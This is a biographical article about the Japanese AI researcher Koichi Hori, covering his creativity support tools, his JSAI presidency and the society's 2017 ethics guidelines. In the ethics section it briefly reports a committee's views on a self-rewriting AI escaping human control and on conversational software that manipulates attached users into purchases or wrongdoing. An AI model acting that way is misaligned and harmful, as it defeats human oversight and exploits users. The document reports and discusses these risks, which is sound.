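# Koichi Hori: creativity support research, AI ethics and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence

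## Hori's education, university posts and offices

Koichi Hori (堀浩一) is a Japanese artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who taught at the University of Tokyo from 1988 to 2022. Much of his research concerned creativity support, meaning computer systems that help people form their own ideas and designs. He was president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) from 2008 to 2010. He later sat on the committee that wrote its 2017 ethical guidelines, and he advised the Japanese government on AI policy. He came to AI governance as an engineer who built systems. In *Organizing AI ethics dynamically with the connection to the internal AI specifications*, the final report of a project he led from 2018 to 2021, Hori wrote that the worldwide debate on AI ethics was having little effect on how AI systems are designed.

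### An engineer among classical texts

Hori studied at the University of Tokyo, where he later taught. He graduated from the Faculty of Engineering in March 1979 and completed a doctorate in engineering in March 1984, according to the university's *令和3年度退職教員の紹介*, a notice introducing the staff who retired in fiscal 2021.

AI was not yet an established discipline in eastern Japan around the 1970s, according to Nishida (2012) in *The Best of AI in Japan*, a short history by the computer scientist who followed Hori as JSAI president. Nishida places much of the early activity in western Japan, where a Kyoto University group, for instance, showed a face-recognition system at the Osaka Expo in 1970. The field's main international conference did meet in Tokyo in 1979, the year Hori took his first degree. Students at the University of Tokyo traded information and ideas in an informal community called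 AIUEO. Nishida counts Hori among its "graduates", along with Hideyuki Nakashima and Hitoshi Matsubara, who also later became JSAI president. The university had one established group in the area, which Setsuo Ohsuga had set up to process knowledge using logic. Hori later worked with Ohsuga on a grant project in 1994 and on a JSAI book series.

Hori's first job was at the National Institute of Japanese Literature, a research institute that the national universities shared. He became a research assistant there in April 1984 and an associate professor in June 1986. The National Institute of Informatics' *Hori Koichi*, his entry in a public database of Japanese research grants, lists several projects he took part in to put the literature institute's holdings into a form that scholars could search by computer.

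The first project, under Hiroshi Koyama, ran from 1985 to 1987 and dealt with a database for literary research. The keywords for the literature projects include an online catalogue of old Japanese books, optical discs, software for handling Japanese character sets, a full-text system and *Tsurezuregusa*, a famous fourteenth-century collection of essays. Masahiko Oka led a second project in 1987 and 1988 on illustrations from the early Edo period, which began in 1603. Its keywords include image cropping, coordinates, tags and a thesaurus, which suggests that the team cut pictures out of digitised pages, recorded the positions of things in them and attached standard search terms.

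Koyama then led the development of a CD-ROM version of the literature database from 1988 to 1990. Scholars could use it on a personal computer without connecting to the institute's computer. From 1991 to 1994, Hisashi Yasunaga led a feasibility study on rules for describing the texts of classical works. Its tools included SGML (Standard Generalized Markup Language), an older language related to the code behind web pages. An editor puts markers around parts of a text to identify them as, for example, titles, verses or notes. A separate file, the document type definition, sets which markers may appear and in what order. Software can then search for a word in the verses alone, which it cannot do if verses are identified only by their layout on the page.

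Hori had left the institute by April 1988, so he continued the collaboration for some years from his next post. He took part in all of these projects but led none of them, so they are weak evidence of what he built himself, though good evidence of what he worked on in his twenties and thirties. He was still working with historical material in 2009, when he published a paper with Mina Akaishi and others on ways to visualise the promotion histories of Japanese court nobles. From 2013 to 2016 he was a member of Akaishi's project at Hosei University on organising historical knowledge.

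### An AI laboratory in an aerospace department

In April 1988 Hori returned to the University of Tokyo as an associate professor at its Research Center for Advanced Science and Technology (RCAST). He became a professor in the Graduate School of Engineering in December 1997. He retired in March 2022 from the school's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics, where his field was artificial intelligence.

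The National Institute of Informatics' grant database differs from the University of Tokyo's sequence above. It lists Hori as an associate professor in the Faculty of Engineering for 1993 and 1994, and as a professor at RCAST for 2003–2007 and 2009, years for which the retirement notice lists him only in the Graduate School of Engineering. The database takes its affiliations from grant projects, so these years are not dates of appointment.

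The difference probably stems from how the centre was organised. RCAST began without a faculty and therefore without students of its own, according to the University of Tokyo's *第3章 教育*, a chapter on the centre's teaching. Some of its staff also held cooperating chairs in the Graduate School of Engineering, and their graduate students studied at RCAST's Komaba campus while formally belonging to the main campus at Hongo. Later RCAST in effect ran a whole department of the graduate school, Advanced Interdisciplinary Studies. A professor could therefore appear under either name.

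University Journal Online, a news site on Japanese universities, reported on the AI laboratory that Hori ran in an aerospace department with the associate professor Takehisa Yairi. Machines in outer space should be able to judge their situation and act without a human operator, so the laboratory studied machine learning, probabilistic reasoning and intelligent robotics. It also studied how machines could serve as tools that let people use their intellect to the full. This creativity support research had less to do with space, but it is linked to aerospace through engineering design. In 1997 and 1998, around the time he became a professor, Hori held a grant for AI in systems integration, the job of making many separately designed parts work as one system. Building an aircraft or a spacecraft is a standard case of that problem.

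The laboratory's project on search drones belongs to the first line. Hori and Yairi worked with Sky Robot, a company that develops and sells industrial drones, on a system for finding people who go missing in a disaster or an accident. Several drones each collect information about the person's position. Any one reading may be off, so the software uses probabilistic reasoning to combine them into a more accurate estimate. The partners planned to install the system on the drones and mentioned security systems as a possible later use. University Journal Online reported on the project as the research was starting, and it did not give accuracy figures or describe a search in the field.

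The University of Tokyo's Artificial Intelligence Lab, which now bears Yairi's name, is based at RCAST and is still affiliated with both Advanced Interdisciplinary Studies and Aeronautics and Astronautics. Its members describe AI both as an "objective", the study of what intelligence is, and as a "means", the question of how to use it.

Hori also held a research post outside the university. In a 2018 article about a society full of AI that nobody recognises as AI, he gave his position as team leader at the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project, part of a large national research institute.

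### President of JSAI

Researchers founded JSAI in 1986, when AI work in Japan was expanding fast and a large national project on "fifth-generation" computers was under way. Nishida describes its main task as helping AI researchers in Japan communicate with one another and with colleagues abroad. It publishes a journal and a series of research papers, runs special interest groups and holds an annual conference. Anyone may present a paper at the conference without competitive review, provided that it is relevant to AI and not offensive. Membership grew every year until 1993, through a period when interest in AI had slumped elsewhere, and was around 3,000 in 2012.

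Hori became vice-president of JSAI in June 2006, with responsibility for awards, according to the society's annual report for fiscal 2007 (*平成19年度事業報告書*). He chaired the 2007 national conference in Miyazaki and the committee behind the book series "The Science of Knowledge" (知の科学), which included his own book on creativity support, published in September 2007. JSAI lists him as its 12th president, from 12 June 2008 to 10 June 2010, between Riichiro Mizoguchi and Toyoaki Nishida. The society's journal printed his greeting as the new president in July 2008.

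The main change during Hori's term was a new strategy committee, which he chaired. The board had approved it in April 2008, two months before he took office, when Mizoguchi was still president, so it was not Hori's initiative alone. According to JSAI's report for fiscal 2008, *平成20年度事業報告書*, the committee's job was to work out short-term and long-term plans for the society. Its two subcommittees, one on business models and one on new activities, considered what members got for their fees, how AI research should be evaluated, and how the society could use its intellectual property and savings.

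In February 2008 JSAI had to explain to its supervising ministry why its retained funds exceeded 30 per cent and how it would improve the situation. In fiscal 2009 the society moved a large part of its surplus into two reserves, one for revitalising its activities and one for commemorative projects, with the stated aim of reducing its retained funds.

According to JSAI's report for fiscal 2009 (*平成21年度事業報告書*), two of the committee's proposals took effect in Hori's second year. One was the Field Innovation Award (現場イノベーション賞), a prize for AI proven in practical use. A selection committee under the vice-president, Kazuo Sumida, chose two winners from 11 nominations. Gold went to IBM's research laboratory in Tokyo for its work on text mining, the extraction of patterns from large bodies of text. IBM had turned this research into a commercial product. Silver went to Atsushi Sato of the electronics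 company NEC for a classification method called generalized learning vector quantization. Nishida reports that NEC used the method in a face-recognition system that picked out the right person from 1.8 million people 95 per cent of the time. JSAI planned to present the first awards on 10 June 2010, the day Hori's term ended.

The other proposal was for an international meeting. JSAI had been attaching international workshops to its national conference, but in August 2008 the board decided to stop. In November 2009 JSAI held the workshops separately in Tokyo, as the JSAI International Symposia on AI (JSAI-isAI). The attendance figures in the three annual reports give some idea of the effect.

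| | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National conference: presentations | 352 | 411 | 399 |
| National conference: participants | 572 | 645 | 622 |
| International workshops: presentations | 66 | 35 | 46 |
| International workshops: participants | 119 | 70 | 79 |
| Participants from abroad | 16 | 11 | 27 |

The separate symposium drew more than twice as many people from abroad as the previous year's workshops, and they came from 14 countries instead of five. It was still small, with fewer participants overall than the 2007 workshops. The national conference's jump in 2008 was not due to Hori's presidency, since that meeting opened the day before he took office. Membership kept falling slightly. JSAI had 2,649 regular members at the end of March 2009, 31 fewer than a year earlier, and reported another small drop the year after.

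Interest groups on AI in finance, bodily knowledge (manual skills that are hard to put into words), evolutionary computation and compiling information from many sources also started in these two years. The board had approved the finance group in December 2007, under Mizoguchi, so the date of a group's first meeting does not reliably show who proposed it. In June 2009 the society set up an archives committee under Nishida to collect its past publications and recordings and sort out their copyright. JSAI credits nearly all of this to committees and the board. The contributions that can be attributed to Hori himself are chairing the board and the strategy committee, and giving a keynote lecture at the 2009 conference in Takamatsu on the past, present, near future and distant future of AI research. He also wrote single-page pieces for two of the society's anniversaries, *On the Twentieth Anniversary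 Issue* (2006) and *At the 25th Anniversary of JSAI* (2011).

Ethics was only a small part of the society's business at the time. In March 2009 one director, Fumihiro Maruyama of Fujitsu Laboratories, was responsible for "ethics", as he had been a year earlier under Mizoguchi. The March 2010 list of directors has no such entry, and JSAI reported no ethics committee in either year of Hori's presidency. The committee that drafted the 2017 guidelines came later, and Hori joined its work as a former president.

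## His research on computer support for creative work and ethical design

Hori was working on creativity support by the early 1990s, long before he joined any ethics committee. A creativity support system arranges material in ways that may suggest ideas to users, but the users come up with the ideas themselves. It is meant for people starting a task such as designing a satellite or planning a thesis, when they often cannot yet say what the problem is. Expert systems, which dominated applied AI in the 1980s, work differently. Their builders interview specialists and write the specialists' knowledge as rules, which the program applies to new cases. A doctor who enters a patient's symptoms, for instance, gets back a diagnosis. This approach works if the user can state the problem and the problem has a right answer.

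From 1991 to 1993 Hori took part in a project on forming concepts from language and patterns, led by the psychologist Giyoo Hatano, according to the grant database of the National Institute of Informatics (NII). In 1994 he published a system for aiding "creative concept formation". In 2004 he wrote the chapter on creativity in an introduction to cognitive science that Hatano co-edited.

### Liquidization and crystallization

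Hori calls his method "knowledge liquidization and crystallization". *Organic Perspectives of Knowledge Management* (Hori, Nakakoji and colleagues, 2004) explains it with a scene from a clothing shop. A customer is considering a jacket, and a good sales clerk tells a story about the customer wearing it to a wedding party. The clerk bases the story on facts about the jacket and details the customer has mentioned in passing. The story then becomes part of the knowledge about the jacket, and the customer may want something different from before. On this view, knowledge arises between real objects, representations such as words and pictures, and the concepts in people's minds, but a computer can store only the representations.

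The usual approach to managing knowledge is to collect pieces that are consistent with one another, generalise them into one structure and apply the structure to new cases. Hori and colleagues object that the pieces are consistent only within a certain context, so the structure works only there. Their alternative is a cycle, which Hori's side built into a prototype at the University of Tokyo called the Knowledge Nebula Crystallizer (KNC). It has four steps:

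1. People put documents into the system, such as research papers and interview transcripts.
2. The program liquidizes each document, which means that it cuts the text into small elements and adds links to other elements that might be related. It uses a set of keywords that someone has chosen by hand, and calculates how much weight each keyword has in different contexts.
3. A user describes a current interest. The program crystallizes the store around it by selecting relevant elements and arranging them into new documents, each from a different viewpoint.
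4. The user reads the results, notices a connection and writes something new, which goes back into the store.

The output in step 3 has to leave the user enough room to imagine something that is not there yet, but it does not have to be correct.

To illustrate this, Hori and colleagues invented a master's student called Jane, who uploads a two-page description of her thesis topic. About ten seconds later, she gets several editions of a report on her research group's past work, assembled from parts of the group's papers. Six months later, she uploads her finished thesis, and the KNC breaks it up for the next student. They say the KNC in the story is idealised, so the scenario shows what they wanted the system to do, not how well it worked.

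Hori tried the method on real design work in a grant project he led from 2003 to 2006, in which the KNC liquidized documents that engineers had written while designing an artificial satellite. In the final report, *Study on dynamic structuring of knowledge sources for creativity support*, Hori, Akaishi and colleagues (2006) describe their original contribution as the finding that liquidization is harder and more important than crystallization, on which most earlier research had concentrated. This is plausible, because whoever cuts up a document has to guess what a future reader will need. If the cut separates a design decision from the reason for it, rearranging the pieces later cannot reconnect them.

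The same problem came up in the design of industrial moulds. According to RCAST, where Hori had his laboratory, a mould designer needs to know the situation and reasoning behind a colleague's solution. The mould version of the tool is therefore synchronised with the drawings in the designer's CAD (computer-aided design) software, so that designers can record this context during their daily work. In a third application, Amitani and Hori worked with an advertising company on the design of events and ran a user study of the KNC there. They took on the project because companies had accepted that theories of knowledge creation were important but had not learned how to apply them.

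Hori's 180-page book *創造活動支援の理論と応用* (Theory and Application of Creativity Support), published in 2007, came out of the satellite grant. It is one of only two works that the University of Tokyo listed under his research when he retired. The cycle has received modest attention abroad, with 24 citations in Scopus for the 2004 paper by Hori and colleagues.

### Whether knowledge is an asset

In *Do Knowledge Assets Really Exist in the World and Can We Access Such Knowledge?*, Hori (2005) argued that knowledge changes with its context, so computer systems should help it evolve as well as give people access to it. He criticized the classic view that knowledge is well articulated and universal, which underlies the way companies often speak of knowledge as an asset they can own, store and retrieve unchanged.

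An obvious problem is that some knowledge should not evolve. An engineer who looks up the breaking strength of an alloy needs the correct figure, and the same one everyone else on the project is using. The KNC cannot guarantee either. Hori and colleagues write that their systems treat information only as more or less relevant, not as "correct", and that the user has to judge its validity. An outdated figure for a satellite's battery could be highly relevant and still cause the satellite to fail. The researchers do accept that organisations need stable and reliable information, and the KNC itself depends on a fixed set of keywords.

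This objection refutes the strong claim that no knowledge is a fixed asset, but the method depends only on the weaker claim that documents organised for one purpose are hard to reuse for another. Anyone who has searched through old meeting minutes will find that easy to believe.

There is also a business case for speaking of knowledge as an asset. *A Firm as a Knowledge-creating Entity* (2000) presents knowledge, together with the ability to create and use it, as the most important source of a firm's lasting competitive advantage. RCAST promoted the mould tool in much the same terms, treating knowledge as an asset to protect. Design drawings were leaking abroad, and RCAST argued that rivals would find it hard to copy knowledge that existed only as fragments tied to particular people and organisations. Andriessen (2008), in *Intellectual capital*, agreed with the critic Karl-Erik Sveiby that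 the main issue in this debate is the dominance of metaphors that turn knowledge into a thing. Hori's vocabulary of liquids and crystals does not entirely avoid such metaphors.

### S-Conart, a shop for people who don't know what they want

Hori and Hiroko Shoji of Chuo University modelled an online system, S-Conart (short for "concept articulator for shoppers"), on the skill of shop clerks. They had watched customers and clerks in real shops and found two kinds of purchase. Some customers arrive with clear requirements and look for a product that meets them. Others have only a vague wish, which becomes clearer as they talk to the clerk. Online shops catered for the first kind. A good clerk sometimes helped the second kind by reacting in an unexpected way, which gave the customer a new viewpoint, and then describing how the customer would use the product, which made the new viewpoint easier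 to accept. Shoji and Hori call these two steps "conception" and "conviction".

S-Conart sold Japanese sake, or simulated selling it. To bring about conception, it showed the bottles as points on a map, using multidimensional scaling. In its common form, this technique takes a measure d(i, j) of how different each pair of items is and looks for positions x on a flat surface that minimize the sum of (d(i, j) − |x(i) − x(j)|)² over all pairs. Similar sakes therefore end up close together. The program coloured bottles that matched the user's chosen attributes orange and showed the others in blue. To bring about conviction, it offered comments about possible occasions for drinking each sake, and a separate window of words taken from all the comments.

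Shoji and Hori tested the map on eight people, two for each combination of high or low interest in sake and high or low familiarity with computers. Each person did one task with the map and another with an ordinary list, and had up to 30 minutes for each. One task was to spend at most 10,000 yen on three bottles for a winter party where about six friends would eat a strongly seasoned hotpot. The other was to buy for an office welcome party of about 15 people, some of whom did not drink sake, for 15,000 yen. Afterwards the participants watched a video of themselves and explained what they had been thinking at each step.

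The researchers coded these explanations into small mental steps and counted how often something on the screen led to a new plan without a deliberate decision in between. One man, for example, was looking for reasonably priced *ginjo* sake from the north when he noticed a blue point. It was a *junmai*, another type, and he reorganised his search around that type. Such jumps happened often with the map in all four groups, though more often among people who knew about sake. Familiarity with computers made no apparent difference.

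This comparison supports the map less strongly than it seems to, because the list showed only bottles that matched the user's criteria, which gave users little chance to notice any others. Shoji and Hori concede that fewer jumps with the list might be "a matter of course". A list with the non-matching bottles greyed out would have been a fairer comparison, because it would have separated the effect of the layout from that of the filter.

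In a second experiment, eight other people used the map with the comments, and then the map with both the comments and the word window. One of them clicked on "yogurt", a word that seemed to have nothing to do with sake, found several bottles that reviewers had described that way and began to look for that flavour. This time people who knew little about sake changed their plans about as often as the experts did. Shoji and Hori concluded that comments supply the background knowledge that novices lack. They acknowledge that the difference between novices in the two experiments could also come from the different participants. Everyone also used the word window second, after half an hour's practice, which could have affected the results. Both experiments measured changes of mind during shopping, which suits a theory of how ideas form, but neither measured whether people chose better sake or were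 happier with it.

### Dfrome, a tool for ethical design

Hori's work on ethical design began as design research, ten years before his grant on AI ethics. In *A Methodology to Design from The Ethics Level*, presented at JSAI's 2008 conference, Sekiguchi and Hori (2008) proposed that engineers should consciously design a product's social role. Kaira Sekiguchi was then at the university's Graduate School of Engineering, and completed a doctorate on the subject in 2022. Engineers already described a product as a hierarchy of materials, parts, subsystems and the whole, and designers had later added a level for the interaction between product and user. Sekiguchi and Hori put an "ethics level" on top, for values such as freedom, human rights and cultural diversity.

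The grant paid for work on applying this to AI. Hori gave an invited talk at a UNESCO roundtable on AI in 2018, which NII lists under the title "Creativity Support <-> AI Ethics". Sekiguchi and Hori wanted to use a creativity support tool to get engineers to think about ethics, and expected this thinking to make the engineers more creative. They call this "generative ethics", and contrast it with ethics as a brake on research. Other design researchers have taken up the same theme. The editorial *Ethics as Creativity in Design* opens with the complaint that a top-down approach makes ethics look like a set of restrictions.

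Sekiguchi and Hori's tool is a website called Dfrome, for "design from the ethics level". An engineer describes a design as a chain of changes, each in the form "if A changes to B, then C will change to D". The chains branch into a tree, with space at the sides for the engineer's personal reasons and next steps. Their example is a self-checkout machine that uses AI to recognise goods, which they compare with a system that helps bakery cashiers recognise different kinds of bread.

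| | Self-checkout | Help for the cashier |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Handles the checkout by itself | Lists the likely breads when it is unsure |
| Effect on cashiers | It replaces them | Their work becomes easier |
| Effect on people's work | Many lose their income | More people find jobs |
| Effect on society | Less freedom and equality | More freedom and equality |

Dfrome does not check any of these links. The bakery tree also includes a prediction that shop owners will save on unproductive staff costs, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction of more jobs. An engineer who sees the two branches side by side might notice this, and the tool is meant to help in this way.

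The knowledge base also consists of trees, and it held 69 by September 2018. Some came from AI ethics documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles (a short list from the Future of Life Institute), a long report on ethical design from the engineering body IEEE, and risk scenarios from a Japanese government conference. Others described machine-learning methods or drones. Sekiguchi and Hori entered them by hand, usually with one principle or case per tree. This is the same liquidization process used on satellite documents, applied here to guidelines. They think a neutral collection of ethical views is impossible and do not aim for one.

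To use the knowledge base, the engineer types in a sentence, such as a line from a paper's abstract, and asks for social effects or for the component technologies needed. The program turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar wording and subject matter have vectors that point in similar directions. It then looks for a stored chain that starts near the engineer's sentence. The engineer can ask for a chain that continues in a familiar direction or one that goes somewhere else. The program skips any chain within 30 degrees of one it has already chosen.

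Similarity between texts can suggest things to think about, but it is a poor guide to what will happen. Sekiguchi and Hori once entered a description of small drones into their tool, which ranked a chain leading to military use sixth. A discussion with a law expert had suggested that drones built from openly known technology would give no army an advantage, so they added the words "based on transparent technologies", and the military chain fell to sixteenth. The drop shows that the new wording was less similar to the stored text, but it is not evidence that armies would lose interest in the drones. Sekiguchi and Hori themselves say that the tool's results guarantee nothing.

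### Testing it on four students

In *Can Ethics Enhance Creative Design Activity?*, Sekiguchi and Hori (2019) tried Dfrome on four master's students from the university's AI Lab. Two worked on drones, one on data analysis and one on deep learning. The students had to think aloud while writing down how their own research would affect people. Each had 20 minutes with Dfrome and 20 minutes without it, and could search the web both times. Two students used Dfrome first and two used it second. Afterward, the students completed a questionnaire and an interview.

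The two who started with Dfrome soon began to think about wider effects. One said he had considered the benefits of his work before but never the risks. The two who started with a web search mostly looked up issues they already had in mind. One, who worked on data analysis, kept researching the same problem of uncertainty even after switching to Dfrome.

Both students researching drones said the session would probably lead them to reconsider their research topics. One had planned for outdoor use, but after Dfrome showed him a scenario about shops tracking customers through radio tags, he decided to look at indoor use and its problems. The other said using the tool was like talking to his supervisor.

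Sekiguchi and Hori conclude that ethical viewpoints enabled users to produce more creative designs. The study supports only the narrower claim that this can happen. Two students out of four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). The students also came from the laboratory that produced the tool, and they reported on themselves. Their ideas were not rated for novelty by anyone unaware of which tool they had used.

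A simpler explanation than the ethics level for the drone students' success is that the knowledge base held six trees about drones, which gave these students more relevant material to read. Sekiguchi and Hori noticed this and took it as a reason to add more content. A better test would give one group Dfrome and another the same scenarios as a plain document, which would show whether the hierarchy and the search add anything. The researchers planned larger experiments, and in 2021 they published *Designing ethical artifacts has resulted in creative design*, a 48-page paper of empirical studies, in the journal *AI & Society*.

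### Use since Hori's retirement

That same year, Sekiguchi and Hori (2021) reported in *Grass-roots AI Network for Supporting Ethical Design Practice* that it was still rare for engineering projects to make positive use of AI ethics. Dfrome had few users then. Most of its growth came after Sekiguchi and Yukio Ohsawa, a professor in the same engineering school, began to run workshops with it in April 2022, the month after Hori retired. Sekiguchi and Ohsawa (2024), in *How Can We Motivate People to Practice Ethical Design?*, count over 600 users by October 2024, 27 times as many as before the workshops, which implies about 22 at the start. The number of trees grew sevenfold, to about 1,400. Much of this use was only loosely related to AI ethics, because the workshops were about how to create *nigiwai*, a lively atmosphere, in places such as city districts and offices. Students and professionals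 in systems innovation, information technology and medicine made up 59 per cent of users, and people from philosophy seminars 2 per cent.

In May 2025 Sekiguchi, Ohsawa and Hori, who was by then an executive director of the National Institutes for the Humanities, received a special AI ELSI Award from JSAI for work on AI ethics and the relationship between AI and society. The award also covered a newer tool, HieNaR, which helps people trace the output of generative AI back to the worldview behind it. JSAI's ethics committee, on which Hori had once sat, runs the award, so the award is not a wholly independent judgement. Dfrome had over 800 users and about 1,500 trees by the time they applied, according to the developers' figures in the University of Tokyo's *Project Researcher Kaira Sekiguchi, Professor Yukio Ohsawa and Emeritus Professor Koichi Hori* (2025). Since October 2024 the number of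 users had grown by about a third and, if both counts define trees the same way, the number of trees by only about 7 per cent. This suggests that many of the new users had not saved a design of their own.

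## The JSAI ethics committee and its 2017 guidelines

JSAI set up its ethics committee in 2014, four years after Hori's presidency ended. At a public debate, the committee's chair, Yutaka Matsuo, explained that it was formed while Hitoshi Matsubara was president and public attention to AI was rising, according to JSAI's detailed record (2017). One public comment submitted for the debate instead traced the committee to the "cover problem", a row about sexism in early 2014 after the cover of JSAI's journal showed a robot in the form of a young woman holding a broom. The two explanations are compatible, and one committee member, Hiromitsu Hattori, said his own interest in AI and society began with the public reaction to the cover.

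### Members and motives

Matsuo's slides for a June 2016 debate, which JSAI put online, list nine committee members. Five were AI researchers: Matsuo, Hori, Hattori, Toyoaki Nishida and Hideaki Takeda. The others were Arisa Ema, who studies science and technology in society, the science fiction novelist Satoshi Hase, the science writer Katsue Nagakura, and Makoto Shiono, a business strategist with a law degree. Members of the public complained in 2017 that the committee had no academic lawyer or ethicist.

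Hori was an ordinary member of the committee. The author notes to its joint article *人工知能と倫理* (2016) ("Artificial Intelligence and Ethics") list Matsuo as chair since 2014, and Hori as a past president of JSAI and an adviser to it since 2010. According to Hori's note, he was interested because AI, which he had studied as a tool for more creative work, no longer seemed likely to remain a mere tool. The slides do not give the date he joined. In May 2017 he still spoke for the committee as "we", and in August 2018 JSAI announced a new chair and an updated list of members.

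The slides describe the committee's mission as clarifying AI's effects on society, good and bad, and discussing them with the public. They also describe a worry that, during an AI boom, people outside the field might issue something like "three laws of AI" without much thought, and that politicians or marketers might then use them for their own purposes. The model for such laws is the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The committee wanted AI researchers to speak for themselves before that happened. In the joint article, Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues (2016) write that they had long wished for three laws of AI as clear as Asimov's, but that the issues were too varied to be summed up so easily.

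Their article presents views the committee had largely agreed on, so it is not evidence of what Hori in particular thought. The AI experts on the committee were mostly sceptical about risks from AI itself, such as a system that rewrites itself and escapes human control, because in 2016 nobody had a workable way to build one. But they accepted that experts had misjudged technologies before. They also found some technical work on accidents convincing, including a Google team's analysis of systems that pursue a badly specified goal.

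They considered the people who use AI a more immediate danger. One example was the Dallas police's use of a bomb on a remote-controlled robot to kill a suspect in July 2016. Another, which they thought had received too little attention, was software that people grow fond of by talking to it, and that could then get them to buy things or do wrong. The committee's first practical response was a code of ethics for researchers. Matsuo later said that the members had debated many times what "AI ethics" meant but could not agree on that, or even on what AI was, so they started with researchers' conduct as a base.

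### The draft code and Tutiya's criticisms

The committee presented JSAI's *人工知能研究者の倫理綱領(案)* (2016), a draft code of ethics for AI researchers, at a public debate on 6 June 2016 during the society's annual conference. The draft had ten articles, which everyone who researches or develops AI was to pledge to obey. A notice at the top identified it as a draft for comment that did not represent JSAI's official view.

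One of the speakers was the philosopher Shun Tutiya, whose slides were titled *「人工知能の倫理」?* ("The ethics of AI"?) (Tutiya, 2016). He argued that AI researchers should not talk about the ethics of AI yet, because they had not decided what responsibility they bore to society for their results. He added that they were only one group among many in a society with AI. For both reasons, he considered a code indispensable. He compared it to the Hippocratic oath and said it would show that AI research is embedded in society and that the researchers are not a cult.

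In criticizing the draft, he sorted nine of its articles into two groups. Four (harm to others, obeying the law, privacy and fairness) cover ethics that apply to any citizen. The other five (honesty, checking results and warning of dangers, educating the public, accountability and self-improvement) are duties of experts, which he said overlapped and needed sorting out. He also wanted a "meta-clause" requiring people to follow the code and to make others follow it. He said the code should not declare what cannot be done, and that a separate set of action guidelines should make the code concrete.

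Three of the articles overlap. One called on researchers to explain the technical limits of their systems, another to educate the public about AI's possibilities and limits, and a third to warn society of dangers. The first article is also probably an example of what Tutiya meant by declaring the impossible, since it said that researchers "must" eliminate threats to the safety of humanity, which no individual researcher can do.

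### What the final text changed

The committee revised the draft in December 2016 and took comments from JSAI's editorial committee and board. In February 2017 the board approved the result, which was now called "guidelines" (倫理指針) instead of a "code". JSAI announced the approval on 28 February. The table summarises the published guidelines and lists the draft articles that each one appears to come from.

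| Article | What it asks of members | Draft articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contribution to humanity | Serve peace, safety and the public interest, protect human rights and dignity, and try to remove threats to human safety | 1 |
| 2. Laws and regulations | Respect the law, intellectual property and agreements, and never use AI with intent to harm | 7, 8 |
| 3. Privacy | Respect privacy and handle personal data as the law requires | 9 |
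| 4. Fairness | Take care not to discriminate, and try to let everyone use AI on equal terms | 3 |
| 5. Safety | Pay attention to safety, control and necessary confidentiality, and try to inform and warn users | New |
| 6. Integrity | Make no false or vague claims, and explain the limits of one's own systems | 2 |
| 7. Responsibility to society | Check the results of one's AI, warn of dangers, and try to prevent misuse and protect whistleblowers | 5, 10 |
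| 8. Dialogue and self-development | Learn from society, keep improving one's skills and support others who want to | 4, 6 |
| 9. Compliance by AI | See below | New |

Three mergers removed much of the overlap. The new order also matches Tutiya's two groups, with the citizens' duties in articles 2 to 4 and the experts' duties in articles 6 to 8. A member of the public asked in 2017 how the committee had decided the order. It likely followed Tutiya's scheme, although Matsuo credited only the editorial committee and the board when he described the revision.

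The draft had also told researchers to enlighten society and to put forward what they believed was right when the public was mistaken, but the guidelines tell them to listen to society and learn from it humbly. Danit Gal, who chaired the outreach committee of the engineering body IEEE's AI ethics initiative, said in the 2017 debate that this set JSAI apart from other organisations.

The final text omits some of the draft's most concrete rules. The draft forbade researchers to access other people's systems or data without permission, or to reuse personal data for a new purpose without consent. It required them to repair any harm they caused by accident. If they found someone misusing AI, they had to demand an explanation and, if it was inadequate, stop the misuse. The final text is better organised, but it would give less help to a researcher with a specific problem. It also has no article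 on weapons, although the committee, in its joint article, had called for early international discussion of military AI and suggested that Japan might become known as a country that uses AI peacefully.

### The ninth article

Article 9 requires that AI be able to follow the guidelines to the same standard as JSAI's members if it is to become a member of society, or something like one. The draft had no such article. The English version quoted by JSAI has "must abide" without "be able to", which sounds more like an order to machines. In the Japanese version, this ability is necessary for membership but does not give AI a right to it. The article does not apply to AI that nobody proposes to treat as a member.

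The guidelines do not specify what membership would involve. It could mean legal status. Matsuo and colleagues describe a committee discussion about self-driving cars in which members imagined an "artificial person" (人工人) alongside the two kinds of person the law already recognises, human beings and corporations. Such AIs might compete on safety as companies compete on profit. Membership could also mean social acceptance, without any change in the law.

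Matsuo told the 2017 debate that the article was not about existing technology. If people created an AI at that level, it would have to follow the guidelines, and so would any AI it built. Taken literally, this would require the AI to keep improving itself, because Article 8 asks members to keep improving their own abilities. People feared this kind of self-improving machine in the scenarios that the committee's experts had found unrealistic. Article 5, on safety and control, would be the main check on such a machine.

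Gal praised the idea of holding researchers and their technology to the same high standard, which she called revolutionary, but she had three objections to the article. First, people do not understand human intelligence well enough to build a machine modelled on it. Second, the article might create a double standard, since people would expect AI to answer for decisions that depend on data and algorithms made by humans. Third, it was unclear whether AI was supposed to be an equal, a servant or a superior.

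The committee members answered her in different ways:

- Matsuo said that Japanese people had long imagined living alongside robots, as in the comic *Astro Boy*. He expected readers to ask whether an AI could really follow such rules, and wanted the article to make them think about what ethics is.
- Nishida, who had pushed for the article, gave a practical reason. AI was starting to make decisions about lives and property, in driving and in financial trading, but society's legal and social wisdom was all about dealings between people. Giving AI a social or corporate kind of status would allow society to apply that wisdom.
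- Hase said that nobody could yet define a standard more ethical than the human one. If AI became more ethical than people, JSAI might have to rewrite the article.
- Hori said that the committee took no position on whether AI was equal, superior or inferior to humans, because society as a whole should decide that by agreement. He read the article as a question about what people should consider if someone built an AI that could become a member of society.

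Hori then asked Gal what she meant by a double standard. She replied that people expect machines to be rational and moral and to bear responsibility as a person does, but no machine could yet do so. She said that if the guidelines were going to count AI as a member of society, they would also have to give it duties and responsibilities, which she thought the committee had not considered.

The Japanese wording partly answers her objection. A machine that cannot bear responsibility does not meet the condition, so the article does not require anyone to treat it as if it could. Her point about responsibility is harder to answer, because the guidelines do not specify who would be liable if an admitted AI broke them, or what rights it would have. According to JSAI's English summary, when she asked about rights, panellists replied that an AI partner would deserve freedom of expression, but the guidelines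 do not include this.

Hori's reading fits the committee's stated aim of starting a discussion, and it avoids committing JSAI to a view about machine minds. It fits the wording of Article 9 less well, because the article is written as a requirement. The article also makes a code that AI researchers wrote for themselves the test for admission, a matter Hori wanted to leave to society.

### What force the guidelines have

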